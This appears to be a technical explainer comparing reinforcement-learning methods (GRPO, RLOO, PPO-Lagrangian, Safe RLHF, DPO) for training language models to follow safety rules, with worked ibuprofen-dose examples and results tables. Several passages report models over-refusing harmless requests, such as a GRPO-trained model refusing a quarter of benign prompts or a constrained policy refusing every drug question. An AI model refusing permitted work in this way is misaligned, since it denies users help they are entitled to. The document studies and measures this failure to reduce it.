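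The table suggests that removing the critic accounts for only a small part of REINFORCE's gain over PPO. Switching from PPO to a policy gradient with λ = 1 and no clipping, but still with a critic, gained 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Switching from there to REINFORCE, which drops the critic and treats the answer as one action, added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0. Most of PPO's deficit therefore came from how it used the critic or from other settings, probably mainly λ, since clipping made little difference. RLOO's further gains came from comparing answers to the same prompt, which requires generating more of them.

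Neither of these comparisons measured compliance with written rules. But *Back to Basics* argues that low variation in reward is desirable for safety, where one very bad answer can do a lot of harm. On dialogue with Llama, reward variance was 2.7 for REINFORCE, about 3 for RLOO and 3.7 for the policy gradient with a critic. PPO had the lowest, 2.3, perhaps because its answers were so short.

### When every answer gets the same reward

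If all eight answers comply, or all eight break the rule, every reward equals the group's average. Every advantage is zero in both RLOO and GRPO, so the rule reward has no effect on the update. This is harmless when all the answers comply, but when they all break the rule, the policy gets no correction on the prompts where it behaves worst.

The group helps only if it is mixed. If each answer complies with probability p, independently of the others, then all G comply with probability p^G and all G violate with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is

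P_mix = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that an answer complies | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 12.5% or 87.5% | 66% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but they don't reduce the number of answers needed to get a mixed group. At p = 1%, a developer has to generate and judge about 100 answers for each mixed group of eight, and about 135 for each mixed group of 64.

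*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in maths training. It defines the advantage collapse rate as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards are all practically identical. With GRPO, the rate ranged from 28% to 45% for models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across 245 training configurations, the rate early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The configurations differed in problem difficulty, so part of that correlation may arise because hard problems cause both collapse and low accuracy. Still, the rate takes almost no computation, and it reveals a problem that the usual loss curves do not.

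One response is to discard the uniform groups. DAPO discards them and samples again, and *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, leaves out prompts that the model always passes or always fails. This saves computation, but it also means that the model isn't trained on the prompts where it always violates a ban. *RLVP* (2026) instead looks for an additional reward that can differ within such groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists further approaches, including rebalancing the tasks and computing advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token.

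He et al. add imaginary rewards to a uniform group before computing its average and standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers violate the rule and the algorithm adds one imaginary reward of 0.1. The average rises from 0 to 0.011, and each violation gets an advantage of −0.35. The same method gives eight compliant answers +0.35 each. It reduced the collapse rate to between 11% and 18% and raised maths accuracy by 4 to 6 points. However, the penalty only moves the policy away from those eight answers, without giving it a compliant one to learn from.

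### GRPO on harmful requests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in safety training in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. They used GRPO to train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on harmful prompts with a reward of 0 or 1 for safety. In about half of the groups of eight answers, every answer was unsafe. If violations were spread evenly across prompts, even a model that gave unsafe answers half the time would produce such a group only 0.4% of the time. The failures must therefore have been concentrated on particular prompts, which an average violation rate would not show.

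On the difficult prompts, unsafe answers remained common and also became more varied in meaning during training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the other terms in their objective. When all the advantages are zero, only the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, still act on the policy. If every answer the policy can realistically reach is unsafe, the best policy under those two terms gives each answer a probability proportional to

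π₀(y | x)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Here π₀ is the reference model, and the two λs are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Both were 1 in these experiments, so α was 0.5. Suppose the reference model states a dose in four ways, with probabilities of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Taking square roots and rescaling changes these to 56%, 19%, 19% and 6%. The violation rate is still 100%, but the violations are more varied, so later correcting the most common phrasing removes less of the problem.

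This argument depends on the entropy bonus. Without it, α is 1 and the optimum is the reference model. Omitting the bonus would remove this cause of variety, but the violations would remain.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, called Beacon, has four parts:

- **Filtering.** The algorithm pairs the answer with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, then the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It trains on the three quarters of pairs with the largest gaps. In the ibuprofen group, it would keep the pair containing the violation and drop two of the compliant answers.
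- **Safe reference answers.** For each harmful prompt, training also raises the probability of a prepared safe answer, including its reasoning. The policy therefore has an example to imitate even when all its own answers are unsafe.
- **Separate rewards.** On harmful prompts, the reward is a safety score. On harmless prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of safety, usefulness and honesty. A needless refusal that scores 1 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 1 for honesty gets 0.7, while an equally safe and honest answer with a usefulness of 0.9 gets 0.97.
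- **A separate KL penalty.** An extra penalty keeps the policy close to the original model on harmless prompts only, so it does not hold back changes on harmful ones.

The researchers tested the models on three sets of harmful requests and on XSTest, which measures over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their "average safety error" is the mean of the four error rates, so it also counts needless refusals.

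| Model and training | HarmBench: harmful answers | StrongREJECT: harmful answers | WildJailbreak: harmful answers | XSTest: needless refusals | Average safety error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, at the start | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 27.7% | 2.2% | 30.1% | 2.0% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Beacon | 4.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, at the start | 52.3% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 0.4% | 39.1% |
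| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, GRPO | 18.8% | 7.7% | 12.4% | 25.6% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, Beacon | 20.9% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 6.3% |

After GRPO, Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model had almost the same average error, Qwen3-8B because it still complied with many harmful requests and the DeepSeek model because it refused a quarter of the harmless ones. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO raised the average error from 22.6% to 24.9%, because the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. When GPT-6 and human raters replaced the usual safety classifier in judging Qwen3-8B, Beacon's average error was still about 2%.

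Three existing remedies for collapse, designed for other tasks and including one for several weighted rewards, had average errors of 16.1% to 16.5% on Qwen3-8B, slightly worse than plain GRPO. ThinkSafe, a supervised method whose safe answers Beacon uses as references, reached 4.5% without reinforcement learning. Much of Beacon's improvement may therefore come from imitating good answers.

In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, removing the reference answers from Beacon raised the average error from 1.9% to 4.7%, and removing the filtering raised it to 5.4%. With filtering and reference answers alone, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests. Adding the separate rewards and KL penalty cut this to 1.2%, so over-refusal depended heavily on how training treated harmless prompts. The average error seems to be calculated differently here than in the main results, because the run with 14.4% over-refusal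 has an average error of only 2.4%. The averages are therefore a weak basis for ranking the four parts.

### Would a critic solve the problem?

A critic avoids the collapse only temporarily. If it predicts a reward of 0.9 and all eight answers violate the rule, each gets an advantage of −0.9. But the critic also learns from those rewards, so its prediction for that prompt falls towards zero and the penalty shrinks with it. REINFORCE's moving average doesn't adapt to individual prompts, so it would keep penalising the violations for as long as the policy did well on other prompts.

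To see the effect of these penalties, suppose the toy policy with one adjustable number complies with a rule only 1% of the time on some prompt. The table shows how much its log-odds of complying change after one step of size 1 on a group of eight answers.

| Method | All eight violate | One of eight complies | Average over all possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0099 |
| Critic that predicts 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.066 | 0.0099 |
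| Critic that predicts 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.123 | 0.0099 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0.331 | 0.026 |

A baseline doesn't change the average update, so RLOO and both critics make the same progress on average. With the critic that predicts 0.5, almost half of that progress comes from groups without a compliant answer, but the model learns less from each compliant answer. Once the critic is accurate, the uniform groups contribute less than 1% of the progress. GRPO's average update is larger because it divides by the standard deviation, although raising RLOO's learning rate could have a similar effect on this prompt.

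Penalising a group in which all eight answers break the rule is even less useful with a real language model, because it has many ways to break a rule. Lowering the probability of those eight answers moves probability to others, and on such a prompt most of the others are violations too.

A critic can also help by using what it has learned from other prompts. If it has learned to predict a low reward once an answer names a dose, the tokens up to and including the dose get a larger penalty than the tokens after it, even on a prompt where every sampled answer names a dose. RLOO and GRPO lack this information. The benefit depends on the critic being able to distinguish good from bad answers to the same prompt, which *RLVP* and the maths experiments of Li and colleagues both give reason to doubt.

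Chen and colleagues did not test PPO, so there is no direct comparison on harmful prompts. Judging from the arithmetic, a critic would mostly delay the collapse, unless it generalises well from other prompts. A more dependable fix is to include some compliant answers to the difficult prompts in training, by sampling more answers or supplying prepared ones.

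## Treating rules as constraints instead of weighted rewards

With a weighted sum of scores whose weights are fixed, the developer sets the penalty for a violation before knowing how often the trained model will break the rule. If the penalty is too low, the model keeps breaking the rule, and if it is too high, the model may refuse harmless requests. With a constraint, the developer chooses an acceptable violation rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the model meets it.

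### The Lagrange multiplier

The constrained problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the policy's average helpfulness, J_C is its average cost, and d is the limit. The cost of an answer measures how badly it breaks the rule. If every violation has a cost of 1 and every compliant answer has a cost of 0, J_C is the violation rate.

The usual method combines the two goals in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

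L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier λ that minimises it. If a policy exceeds the limit, a larger λ lowers L without end, so no amount of helpfulness can compensate. If a policy stays below the limit, the minimising λ is 0 and only helpfulness counts. The algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. Hold λ fixed and update the policy with A2C, PPO or another method, using R − λC as the reward.
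2. Measure the average cost of the new answers and set λ to max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

Suppose an answer that breaks the rule by naming a dose of ibuprofen has a helpfulness of 1, and one that refers the user to a pharmacist has a helpfulness of 0.6. Breaking the rule earns more reward whenever the multiplier λ is below 0.4. The violation rate starts at 12.5%, against a limit of 5%, and λ starts at 0.5. In this simplified run, each policy update adds λ − 0.4 to the log-odds of compliance. λ then rises by 0.05 for each percentage point the violation rate is above the limit, or falls by 0.05 for each point below it.

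| Round | Violation rate | Multiplier after its update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 11.4% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 7.8% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1.3% | 0.30 |
| 9 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| 12 | 5.8% | 0.04 |
| 14 | 9.8% | 0.44 |

The multiplier rises while the violation rate is above 5% and falls once the rate is below 5%. But it stays above 0.4 for several more rounds, so the policy becomes much stricter than the developer asked for. By round 7 the multiplier is too low to deter violations, and they become common again.

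Each rule can have its own limit and multiplier, so a rule that the policy often breaks gains weight regardless of how many other rules there are. The developer then has to estimate each violation rate separately. At a rate of 1%, a batch of 256 answers contains only two or three violations on average, so the estimate is noisy. An absolute ban has a limit of zero, and because the measured rate can never be below zero, the multiplier can rise but never fall.

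### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they didn't have to decide whether a detailed but dangerous answer was better than a refusal. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons. They also trained the cost model on labels that marked each answer as safe or harmful across 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm. These labels made zero the threshold for harm, so harmful answers should score above it and harmless ones below.

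Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost below zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible answers. They limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They trained the policy with PPO, using separate advantages for reward and cost, and divided the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier λ would not also mean large steps. To keep λ positive, they updated its logarithm, using a moving average of recent costs.

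The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each round included new answers, new annotations and new reward and cost models, and from the second round the researchers also wrote prompts to attack the latest policy. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. Its gains in Elo score, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, correspond to beating Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because the prompts and the reward and cost models improved as well.

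A separate comparison better isolates the effect of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained policies on R − νC with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They then used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness to the detriment of safety, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

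In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight could work as well as a moving multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a KL penalty, the best policy's average cost never rises as the multiplier rises. A binding limit on cost therefore has a matching weight. The authors call this weight a "shadow price" for harm and find it by binary search on a small set of prompts. The seven weights in the Safe RLHF comparison may not have included it. On this view, a moving multiplier helps because it finds the weight during a single training run and adjusts it as the policy changes.

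Chittepu and colleagues used their weight to choose the best of several candidate answers, without any further training. On Llama-3.2-3B the weight was 0.6. Raising it to 2 made the answers less helpful and only a little safer, according to the reward and cost models used for evaluation. Safe RLHF, which they retrained for comparison, still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods they tested.

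### The judge's zero point

A constraint needs a better-calibrated judge than a fixed weight does. If the judge adds 2 to every cost, training with a fixed weight doesn't change, because the baseline subtracts the 2 again. Under a constraint, the same shift could put a policy that meets the limit over it.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that Safe RLHF's cost model can score safe answers as unsafe because it learns from comparisons as well as safety labels. Five answers to one prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels. Even if all five answers are safe, the comparisons push up the cost of the least safe one, possibly past zero, where it counts as unsafe. The researchers also found that the cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in refusals. It rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy as safe. Their own classifier,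 trained only on safety labels, rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with it on 714 of those.

In Dai and colleagues' own tests, the cost models had classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly. Pandit and colleagues' prompts included many jailbreaks and harmless uses of alarming words, which may explain much of the difference.

Such errors can cause over-refusal. If a judge wrongly flags 6% of compliant answers and the limit is 5%, a policy that never breaks the rule still appears to exceed the limit. The multiplier keeps rising until the policy avoids whatever triggers the false alarms, perhaps by refusing every question about drugs. A developer should measure the judge's false-alarm rate before choosing a limit.

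### Why GRPO complicates the multiplier

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group of answers, so the result depends on whether the developer combines helpfulness and cost before or after that division. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders.

The simpler order is to form one reward, S = λ_R · R − λ_C · C, and normalise it. Let Z_R and Z_C be the helpfulness and cost scores after normalising each on its own, and let σ be the standard deviation within the group. The advantage is then

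A = (λ_R · σ_R / σ_S) · Z_R − (λ_C · σ_C / σ_S) · Z_C

Each multiplier is now scaled by the spread of its term. Suppose both multipliers are 0.5, helpfulness has a spread of 2, and one answer in eight breaks the rule, which gives violations a spread of 0.33. The rule's weight relative to helpfulness is then 0.33/2, or about a sixth, even though the multipliers are equal.

Normalising each term before combining them can reverse the update. Suppose the answer that names a dose is 2 points more helpful than the group's average, and its cost is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 above average. If the developer combines the terms first, the result is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.875 = +0.56. Dividing by the spread keeps it positive, so training makes the violation more likely. If the developer normalises each term first, the helpfulness score becomes +1 and the cost score +2.65. The advantage is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2.65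 = −0.82, so training makes the violation less likely.

The factor of a sixth is not entirely due to GRPO. A plain Lagrangian also gives more influence to a score with a larger range, and the multiplier can rise to compensate. GRPO adds a shared denominator, σ_S, which depends on the multipliers. Suppose helpfulness and violations are uncorrelated and helpfulness has a fixed multiplier of 1. The rule then needs a multiplier of about 6 to count equally. Doubling that to 12 raises the rule's effective weight only from 0.70 to 0.89, and cuts the weight of helpfulness from 0.71 to 0.45. Normalising each term before combining them removes this interaction, although the result is no longer the original Lagrangian. RLOO and Dr. GRPO don't divide by the spread, so they give the same result whether the terms are combined before or after computing advantages.

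Girgis and colleagues tested both orders in a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent crosses a board while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. They limited each kind of violation to 1%. Combining the terms first enforced the rules too strongly. Violations fell almost to zero even with small multipliers, and training was less stable. On a driving benchmark, the same order enforced the rule about staying on the road too weakly. The policy fell short of the target even though the multiplier for that rule came close to its maximum.

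The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, rewarding short answers and treating correctness and format as constraints. The driving columns below give an overall score between 0 and 1, and the maths columns give the share of correct answers for each model size. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with multipliers, as in Safe RLHF.

| Method | Driving, real scenes | Driving, synthetic scenes | Maths, 1.5B | Maths, 3B | Maths, 7B |
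|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| GRPO, terms combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| GRPO, each term normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

Normalising each term first beat the other order in every comparison, and beat PPO-Lagrangian in three of the five columns. Still, the better GRPO policy stayed on the road in only 92.8% of real scenes, against a target of 99%. Girgis and colleagues also tried multiplying the scores, so that any serious driving violation reduced the reward to zero. With GRPO, this lowered the driving score on real scenes from 0.651 before training to 0.612. They attribute the drop to losing any gradual signal once a rule is broken.

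None of these tests involved conversational rules. The algebra applies to any set of scores, but when a group contains no violation, only helpfulness affects the update, whichever order the developer uses.

### Oscillation and guarantees on average

In the ibuprofen run, the violation rate averages 4.6% over the 14 rounds, which is within the limit, but a developer who deployed the round-14 policy would get a violation rate of 9.8%. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard guarantees for alternating updates apply only to an average over the whole run. Pandit and colleagues add that averaging the policies of a large model is impractical.

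The swings arise because the multiplier responds to violations that have already happened. Li, Ju and Shroff adjust the updates to account for the expected next change. In their experiments, they replaced the latest excess over the limit, gₜ, with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ in the multiplier's update. If the violation rate has just fallen from 8% to 6% with a limit of 5%, the excess has dropped from 3 percentage points to 1. The update then uses 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the multiplier starts to fall while the violation rate is still above the limit.

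This correction keeps the violation rate in the ibuprofen run between 3.4% and 5.9% from round 4 to round 14, compared with 1.3% to 9.8% in the original. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the full method, which also anticipates changes in the policy, converges to the best policy if the policy's probabilities can be set freely. For a real network, they prove only that it gets close to the best policy, under further assumptions about the errors in each update.

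They also trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The corrected version ended with higher helpfulness and safety scores than the standard one. However, the researchers deliberately chose large steps to make the standard method unstable. Their policy learning rate was about five times Safe RLHF's, and their multiplier's step size was at least 12 times as large. The experiment shows that the corrected version works better than the standard one at poor settings, but it doesn't show a gain at the settings Safe RLHF used.

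Pandit and colleagues avoid the moving multiplier altogether. They maximise

J_R(π) − λ · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

with a fixed λ. The penalty applies only while the policy exceeds the limit, so unlike an ordinary fixed weight, it doesn't push an already compliant policy towards refusing more. In the ibuprofen example, a fixed penalty of 1 makes the violation rate bounce between 3.4% and 7.3%, and smaller policy steps would narrow that range.

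The researchers prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For helpfulness scores between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an excess of at most one percentage point would take a penalty of at least 100. The researchers chose a moderate penalty by experiment, so the proof doesn't cover their trained model. The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy.

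In 1,172 comparisons, human judges preferred their model to the Safe RLHF model 59.5% of the time on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. Their model was trained with both a new cost model and a new penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

### Limits on the average and severe violations

All of these methods limit the average cost, so a model can stay within the limit and still behave very badly in a few cases. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example in which 90 episodes have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The average is 10, which is within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a stricter measure because it averages only the worst cases. For the worst tenth of episodes in this example, it is 100.

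CVaR adds little for a yes/no rule. If 2% of answers break the rule, the worst tenth of answers includes all of them, so its violation rate is 20%. Limiting that rate to 5% is the same as limiting the overall rate to 0.5%. CVaR becomes useful when the judge also scores severity, so that stating a fatal dose is penalised far more than giving a vague hint.

A developer can also use CVaR to update the multiplier. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) shows that the multiplier then rises at least as fast as it would with the average cost, and falls no faster, because the average cost of the worst cases is at least as high as the overall average. This stronger pressure doesn't guarantee that the worst cases will meet the limit. On simulated robots that had to navigate around hazards, Tetteh and Fleming found that standard methods had costs in the worst tenth of cases of 4.4 to 18.2 times the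 limit. In the navigation tasks where they tightened the constraints, the robots stopped doing their job before the worst cases became safe. On walking and running tasks, however, several methods met the limit without losing much performance.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether a policy can reliably be both safe and successful. If the same is true of language models, a strict limit should work better on the ibuprofen question, where a referral is safe and fairly useful, than on requests where every useful answer breaks the rule.

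Researchers have tried several ways to control the worst cases in language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier version of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of answers. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead compare the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's, and can give the worst cases extra weight. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLOO and judged the results with the same cost model they used in training. The version weighted by conditional value at risk (CVaR) gave safe answers to 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before reinforcement learning.

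That version had lower costs than Safe RLHF in the worst cases but a slightly higher average cost, and its answers received lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. Its advantage on new prompts was small. On HarmBench, which was not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged it less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied.

A model can also meet the limit on a sample of prompts by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that adds a safety margin during training, then tests the finished model on held-out prompts. If the test's upper bound on the average cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

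Suppose the limit is 5% and the model breaks the rule in 3% of test answers. The 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 3.9% with 1,000 answers, so the model passes, but about 5.8% with 100 answers, so it fails. This bound relies on Student's t-test, which works badly when violations are very rare. If 100 answers contain no violations, the measured spread is zero and so is the bound, even though a model that breaks the rule 2% of the time has a 13% chance of producing such a sample. A bound based on Hoeffding's inequality avoids this error but needs far more answers to certify a low rate.

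Whichever bound the developer uses, the guarantee covers only the average cost, as scored by the cost model, on prompts like those in the test. An individual answer can still break a rule, and users may find new kinds of prompts that provoke violations.

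## Offline and supervised training compared with online reinforcement learning

All the methods described so far need new answers throughout training and a judge to score them. Once the data has been collected, offline methods need neither new answers nor a judge, so they are simpler to run, much like ordinary fine-tuning. The best-known example is DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the same KL-penalised objective as PPO but never samples answers from the policy during training.

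### From the KL-penalised objective to DPO

The derivation has four steps.

1. The best policy under a KL penalty is π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where π₀ is the reference model and Z(x) is the rescaling factor.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).
3. In the standard preference model, answer y₊ beats answer y₋ with probability σ(R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both answers have the same prompt, so the terms with Z cancel.
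4. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives a loss that contains no reward at all:

m = β · [ log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)) ]

L_DPO = −log σ(m), averaged over the pairs

Suppose the preferred answer in a pair refers the user to a pharmacist and the rejected answer names a dose of ibuprofen. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the referral by 2 and lowers that of the dose by 3, then at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. But the loss would be the same if the referral's log-probability fell by 5 and the dose's by 10. The referral would then be about 150 times less likely than before, and the lost probability would have gone to answers outside the pair.

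### Answers outside the data

PPO applies its KL penalty to answers from the current policy, so it penalises a strange new answer once the policy starts to give it. DPO calculates probabilities only for the answers in its dataset. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and a single preference pair, in which answer 1 beats answer 2. DPO can minimise its loss on this pair while giving most of the probability to answer 3, which is not in the dataset.

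| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the policy gives answer 1 with probability a and answer 2 with probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is at its minimum whenever b is 0 and a is positive, however small. The remaining probability can go to answer 3, which might be a worse violation than answer 2. PPO can't move probability to answer 3, because the reference model never gives that answer and the KL penalty would be infinite.

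Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO finds, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs, also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimises the DPO loss. Their counterexample depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, whereas a real language model gives every answer some probability. A reward model trained on one pair could also overrate answer 3 and lead PPO to the same bad policy. In practice, the difference is that PPO samples answers during training and DPO does not. As answer 3 becomes common, PPO samples it, and if the judge is a rule classifier that recognises the violation, the reward falls and training pushes the policy back.

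In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model used for PPO also overrated some missing answers, but the KL penalty limited the effect of these errors. DPO's problem was far worse on competitive programming, where Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. DPO cut the share of problems solved from 15.2% to zero, and the model often wrote meaningless code. PPO raised the share to 22.4%.

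### PPO and DPO on the SafeRLHF dataset

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on the preference data from Safe RLHF. They merged its separate helpfulness and safety labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The policy was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca's general instruction data. In some runs, they also fine-tuned it on safe answers from the Safe RLHF dataset before preference training.

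The table shows helpfulness relative to the released Safe RLHF model. The scores come from Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, which were not used in training.

| Preference training | Earlier fine-tuning | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | General | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | General | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO | General and safe | 99.6% | +4.47 |
| DPO | General | 55.4% | −4.19 |
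| DPO | General and safe | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO without pairs of two unsafe answers | General and safe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| DPO without pairs of two safe answers either | General and safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on fresh samples, 1 round | General and safe | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on fresh samples, 2 rounds | General and safe | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| DPO on fresh samples, 4 rounds | General and safe | 99.9% | −2.96 |

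The gap between safe-answer rates of 99.5% and 55.4% reflects DPO's worst result. Xu and colleagues attribute the 55.4% to a mismatch between the answers in the dataset and those the model would write. Fine-tuning on safe answers reduced the mismatch, and filtering the pairs raised the rate to 95.8%. But the merged preference rewards helpfulness only when both answers in a pair are safe, and removing those pairs lowered the helpfulness score by 5.3 points.

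In the last three rows, the model wrote new answers in each round, a learned reward model labelled them, and the latest policy became the next reference model. This raised the safe-answer rate to PPO's level, and the rate had already reached 99.9% by the third round. However, the procedure is no longer fully offline and needs a reward model again. Helpfulness was also 7.4 points lower than with PPO after the same earlier fine-tuning. On the older Llama-1-7B, repeated DPO was slightly safer than PPO (100.0% against 98.6%) but again less helpful.

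The experiment did not measure over-refusal, so the low helpfulness scores may come from needless refusals or from poor answers. The safe-answer rates also rely on the type of cost model that Pandit and colleagues found unreliable on jailbreaks and alarming words.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, which they call likelihood displacement. This is harmless if equally good answers become more likely instead, but sometimes answers with the opposite meaning do. In one test, they trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

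This happens because of how a model chooses its next token. The model represents the text so far as a vector h and has another vector W for each token. A token's score is the dot product h · W, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training on one pair moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's, so any component the two vectors share cancels.

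Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for disagreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −1), which points away from disagreement as well as emphasis. Adding this difference to h once changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, adding the difference four times changes these to 23%, less than 0.1% and 77%. The DPO loss at β = 0.1 still falls from 0.693 to 0.474, because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never".

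In a larger test, Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or as harmful. The researchers preferred refusals to harmful answers and used a general reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. Since the models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training.

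The models generated all the answers themselves just before training, so the failure did not come from using another model's data. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, had the same effect as training on the full dataset.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score for longer answers. Let H₊ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and H₋ the sum for the rejected one. The score is

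CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

On two general preference datasets, groups of pairs with higher scores showed more displacement, meaning larger drops in the probability of the preferred answer. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these drops.

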